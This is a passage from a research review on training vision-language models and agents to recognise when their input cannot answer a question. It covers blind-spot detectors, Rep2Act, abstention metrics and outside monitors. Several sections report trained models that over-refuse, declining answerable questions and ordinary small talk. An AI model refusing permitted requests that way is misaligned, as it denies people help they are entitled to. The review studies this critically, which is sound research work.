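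None of the image tests examined how a model acted after it answered. Zhang and colleagues came closest by having models choose another view, but the models made a single choice and never moved through the room. A more direct test would cover one of a robot's cameras partway through a task and record whether the robot slowed down, looked again or carried on as before. The test would also need runs in which the robot didn't need the covered camera, because otherwise a robot that stopped every time would get a perfect score.

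## Training models to recognise their perceptual gaps

Developers can train a system to flag its perceptual gaps, but they need examples of situations in which the system's view misled it. The system can't identify those situations itself, so somebody with a fuller view has to label them.

### Learning from corrections

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, made one of the first direct attempts to train a model to recognise perceptual gaps. Their example is an agent that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the agent's description of a street is the same whether or not an ambulance is there, so it keeps driving when it should pull over, and more practice in the simulator can't fix this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train a second program to predict where the agent's action may be wrong, so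 that the agent can ask a person for help there.

In their definition, a state is a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent. The detector receives only what the agent can observe, so it works only if the missing feature correlates with something observable. For example, an ambulance might register as an unusually large vehicle.

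The labels come from a person who can see the ambulance. In a demonstration, the person drives and the software records where the agent would have acted differently. With corrections, the agent drives and the person steps in when its action is unacceptable. Both kinds of feedback are noisy:

- An "acceptable" label doesn't prove that a state is safe. If an ambulance is present in 2 percent of the situations that look alike, there is a 67 percent chance that 20 checks in a row will find nothing wrong.
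- A difference from a demonstration doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. The person may change lanes where the agent would have slowed down, and both may be fine.

The software combines the labels for each state using the Dawid–Skene algorithm, an older method for reconciling unreliable judges. It first averages the labels and uses the averages to estimate how often safe states and blind spots receive each label. It then uses these error rates to re-estimate whether each state is a blind spot, updates the error rates, and repeats until the estimates settle. When the labels come from corrections, the software can fix one error rate in advance, because a safe state never gets an "unacceptable" label.

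The detector is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Because blind spots are rare, a detector could score well by labelling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until there are as many of them as safe examples. They then use held-back data to set the threshold for flagging a state, so that the detector doesn't flag far too many.

They tested the method on two simple video games, with software playing the part of the person. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit, but some of the fruit in the altered version is bad and the agent can't tell which. In FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes, and flying high near certain copper pipes incurs a penalty of 100 points, but the agent can't see what a pipe is made of. These are the FlappyBird results when the overseer objected only to seriously bad actions:

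| When the agent asks for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| When a detector trained on corrections raises an alarm | −125 | 14% |
| When a detector trained on all differences from demonstrations raises an alarm | −186 | 23% |
| When a detector trained only on differences the overseer found unacceptable raises an alarm | −373 | 5% |
| Always | 13 | 100% |

The detector trained on corrections recovered 58 percent of the difference between never asking and always asking, while making about a seventh of the requests. Demonstrations worked less well because an expert flies low from the start and never shows what happens when the bird flies high near copper. Once the overseer had cleared the harmless differences, almost no warnings remained, and the agent did worse than if it had never asked.

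In Catcher, too, corrections trained a better detector than demonstrations under this lenient overseer. On states absent from the feedback, the detector trained on corrections had an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.27 or less for demonstrations (F1 penalises both missed blind spots and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). The most useful examples therefore came from letting the agent approach its own mistakes. Collecting examples this way would be dangerous on a road, though it is easy in a game.

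*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) gives the problem to an outside observer, who watches an agent and infers which features it can't see. In a small grid world, the method inferred that an agent couldn't tell red from green, and which of the two colours it was probably assuming. When the agent's actions were very noisy and the method didn't account for this, it inferred blind spots that the agent didn't have.

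### Reading insufficiency from internal activations

A vision-language model has no short list of features to compare with the real world. But its internal activations often differ between questions that an image can answer and questions that it can't, as the probes in the previous section showed. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) train models to act on that difference.

They built a set of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, called VAD-R. Half of the questions are unanswerable, mostly because the object is too small in the picture or something hides it. To read the signal, they take the activations h at one layer just before the model starts its reply. They average these over the answerable training questions and over the unanswerable ones. Each new question then gets the score

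z = (h − c) · d / σ

where c is the midpoint between the two averages, d is the direction from the unanswerable average to the answerable one (scaled to length 1), and σ is the spread of the scores. A positive z puts the question on the answerable side.

In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model, this score ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 90 percent of the time. He and Chen found the direction using prompts that asked whether the image was sufficient, but it also worked on prompts that only asked the question, so the signal was present even when the prompt didn't mention sufficiency.

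A classifier can also get such results by exploiting how a test was made. One part of TUBench, an older test, creates unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells, and a classifier that saw only the image could identify these questions more than 99 percent of the time. He and Chen removed questions whose wording gave the label away. On their final test set, classifiers that saw only the question or only the image did no better than chance.

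Their training method, Rep2Act, has two stages, and a third step applies when the model is in use:

1. They freeze the model and train a small classifier to estimate, from the activations in several late layers, the probability that the question is answerable.
2. They train the model to begin its reply with A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and to continue in line with that letter. The penalty for the letter is max(0, 1 − s(v_A − v_U)), where the v's are the model's scores for the two letters, and s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. If U leads A by only 0.4 on an unanswerable question, the penalty is 0.6. Another penalty applies unless the reference reply is clearly more likely after the right letter than after the wrong one.
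3. In use, the software averages the classifier's probability with the model's own. If the classifier gives a 30 percent chance that the question is answerable and the model gives 60, the average is 45 percent and the model abstains. (The 3B model uses equal weights, while a larger one relies mostly on its own letter.)

After training, the 3B model declined 86 percent of the unanswerable test questions, up from 13 percent. It also declined 20 of the 150 answerable questions, though it had attempted all 150 before training. He and Chen conclude that the method doesn't cause excessive refusal. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 refusals, although the untrained model may have answered some of those questions wrongly.

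With both second-stage penalties, the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 86 percent of questions, compared with 73 percent without them. Training that mainly shifted the activations along the answerability direction added less than one percentage point, so strengthening the internal signal isn't enough unless training also ties it to the decision.

Accuracy on three standard image tests fell by at most 0.4 percentage points for the 3B model and 0.6 for the 7B model. The researchers ran these tests with the classifier switched off, using only the model's own letter. This is a slightly different system, but on VAD-R the letter alone was almost as accurate as the letter and classifier combined.

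Other AI models wrote and checked the questions. A person audited 100 of these questions and found 93 clearly correct, so even a perfect model would lose a few points because of imperfect labels.

A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. When asked for the number on a distant blue billboard, a model using an older method that adds a fixed refusal sentence answered that there was no billboard. A robot acting on this answer would look for the billboard elsewhere, when it only needed to move closer.

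### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about camera images, 20 of which the images can't answer. Its developers then train it to abstain more.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, declined | 5 | 16 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 15 | 4 |
| Answerable, right | 72 | 61 |
| Answerable, wrong | 8 | 7 |
| Answerable, refused | 0 | 12 |
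| Overall accuracy | 77% | 77% |

Accuracy hasn't changed, but the model now gives 12 fewer wrong answers and refuses 12 good questions. The training was worthwhile if a wrong answer does more harm than a needless refusal, but the trade would be worse if unanswerable questions were rarer. A model with the rates He and Chen measured for their 3B model would catch about 17 of the 20 unanswerable questions and refuse about 11 of the 80 good ones, so the example is close to a real result.

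*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measures such changes by comparing each reply before and after training. Its excessive-refusal score is the share of previously right answers that the model now withholds. In the example, that is 11 of 72, or 15 percent. Its discretion score is the share of previously missed unanswerable questions that the model now declines. If the model still declines the original five, that is 11 of 15, or 73 percent.

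Improving a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will abstain more appropriately. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of text models, found that, on questions about events after a model's training data ends, models that answered more accurately tended to abstain less appropriately. A training stage that rewards answers a program can verify also made abstention worse.

### Other methods on the same measures

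Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared several standard training methods, including supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, do not change the model's weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, to find the features most strongly linked to abstaining and to answering. While the model reads the prompt, they strengthen the abstaining features and weaken the answering ones.

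| Method and model | Test | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL 7B (He and Chen) | VAD-R | 100% → 88% | 19% → 89% |
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL 7B (Suresh and colleagues) | MoHoBench | 100% → 100% | 35% → 95% |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-VL 7B (Suresh and colleagues) | MoHoBench | 100% → 100% | 35% → 89% |
| Feature steering, LLaVA 1.6 7B (Hasanov and colleagues) | UNK-VQA | 38% → 32% (correctly) | 33% → 50% |

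Fine-tuning looks best, but its perfect score on answerable questions was measured on 176 requests to explain what is in an image. These are among the easiest image questions, so they don't test whether the model would refuse a hard but answerable one. About a third of the unanswerable questions in that test are subjective or philosophical, so a model may learn to recognise many of them from the wording.

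Many of the new refusals also came with an attempted answer. These mixed replies made up as much as 24 percent of the Qwen model's replies after DPO, and 31 percent of a smaller model's after fine-tuning. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) describes a reward scheme aimed at such problems in models that locate a described object in an image. The scheme rewards answering "None" when the object is absent and giving the correct location when it is present. A second stage rewards explaining exactly how the description and the image don't match.

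Steering produced a smaller gain and lost some correct answers, but it balanced abstaining and answering far better than instructing the same model to abstain when evidence was lacking. With that instruction, the model declined 94 percent of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 6 percent of the answerable ones.

### Gaps of a new kind

A model trained on hidden and distant objects may learn to recognise when the evidence is insufficient, or it may only learn what hidden and distant objects look like. Testing it on other kinds of gap can help show which it has learned.

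He and Chen tried their trained 3B model on two such tests. TUBench asks about code, geometry, tables and photographs. UNK-VQA uses photographs and questions that its makers altered to remove the answer. The combined signal ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 57 percent of the time on each test, compared with 93 percent on VAD-R and 50 percent for guessing.

The published averages for UNK-VQA imply that training raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from about 19 to 78 percent, but cut the share of answerable questions it attempted from about 87 to 29 percent, so the model had mostly learned to refuse. Its accuracy still rose from 50.6 to 55.4 percent because slightly more than half of the questions were unanswerable. On TUBench, the same calculation gives a real but small improvement. After training, the model declined 22 percent of the unanswerable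 questions, up from 9, and attempted 90 percent of the answerable ones, down from 96.

He and Chen also report that the model beat GPT-4o on TUBench, with an average F1 score of 53.3 against 52.2 under that test's official prompts. The score covers only the unanswerable questions, and a program that refused every question would get about 65.

Transfer may be poor partly because models represent different gaps differently. The patterns that Pramono and colleagues took from blocked videos and related cases made Qwen3-VL 8B decline far more often in other kinds of scene. Patterns from videos that stopped early raised refusals in those other scenes only from 11 to 15 percent, although they raised refusals on similar videos to 70 percent. The model's internal pattern for these unfinished videos had almost nothing in common with its pattern for a blocked view.

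Including a kind of gap in the examples doesn't guarantee that the model will handle it well either. Hasanov and colleagues included multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, but steering helped little with these. The steered model handled both the original and the altered question correctly in 30 percent of pairs, compared with 41 percent for a simple threshold on the model's confidence. They had kept only examples on which the original model already abstained correctly. If it rarely abstained when the correct option was missing, the features they found would mostly reflect other gaps.

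Results for text models are mixed. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which rewards a model for abstaining and explaining what is missing, reports better refusals on two tests not used in training. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions about time and found that abstention was hard to transfer to other subjects. Abstention learned by imitating examples transferred partly, but reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

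When abstention appears to transfer to new kinds of question, the model can also just be more reluctant to answer in general. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) derived an abstention direction from ordinary question tests and applied it to models answering three unfamiliar sets of questions that called for abstention. The models abstained on 88 to 98 percent of these questions, up from at most 44 percent. But the same intervention raised abstention on small talk from at most 14 percent to between 64 and 90 percent. One model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" by pointing out that there was no prior conversation or context.

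### Self-report or an outside monitor

An alternative to relying on the model is to have separate software, called a monitor, check the sensors or tools directly. If a faulty rear camera keeps sending the same frame, each image looks normal, so training can't enable a model to detect the fault from one image. A monitor can detect it by comparing successive frames. Similarly, a program can list the links in a folder before a deletion, whether or not the agent checks for them.

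Having the model report its own gaps has a different advantage, because the model can consider whether a gap matters for the task. A failed rear camera doesn't affect the car's view of a traffic light ahead, and a monitor that stopped the car for every fault would stop it too often. The model can also report gaps that no designer would think to list in advance, such as a particular billboard being too far away to read.

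However, a model's report can change even when the image stays the same. Suresh and colleagues gave models the same instruction either before or after the question, and moving it switched between 14 and 24 percent of replies between answering and refusing. When the instruction was to refuse if the image lacked evidence, putting it after the question reduced refusals by about 8 percentage points in two models and raised them by 15 in a third. A monitor that compares camera frames gives the same result wherever the instruction is placed.

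The monitor checks only what it was built to check, and it can do even that badly, as NHTSA's findings on Tesla's degradation detection suggest.

Passing the monitor's finding to the model as text is not very reliable, as Luo and colleagues' missing-parts test showed using simulated detector reports. The reports helped all nine models more when they came after the first answer than when they came before the question, but the later message also asked the models to reconsider, which may explain some of the difference. If a monitor is dependable, the surrounding software should act on its warning directly, for instance by slowing the car, instead of relying on the model to take it into account.

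Using both the model and the monitor catches more gaps but raises more false alarms. If each catches 80 percent of gaps and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. If each also independently raises a false alarm in 10 percent of safe cases, a system that stops at either alarm will stop needlessly in 19 percent of those cases.

When a gap is missing from both the designers' list and the training examples, the monitor's misses and the model's are unlikely to be independent. The first sign of the gap may then be an unexpected result or a person stepping in. Developers can add that case to the monitor's checks and the model's training data only after the system has run into it.
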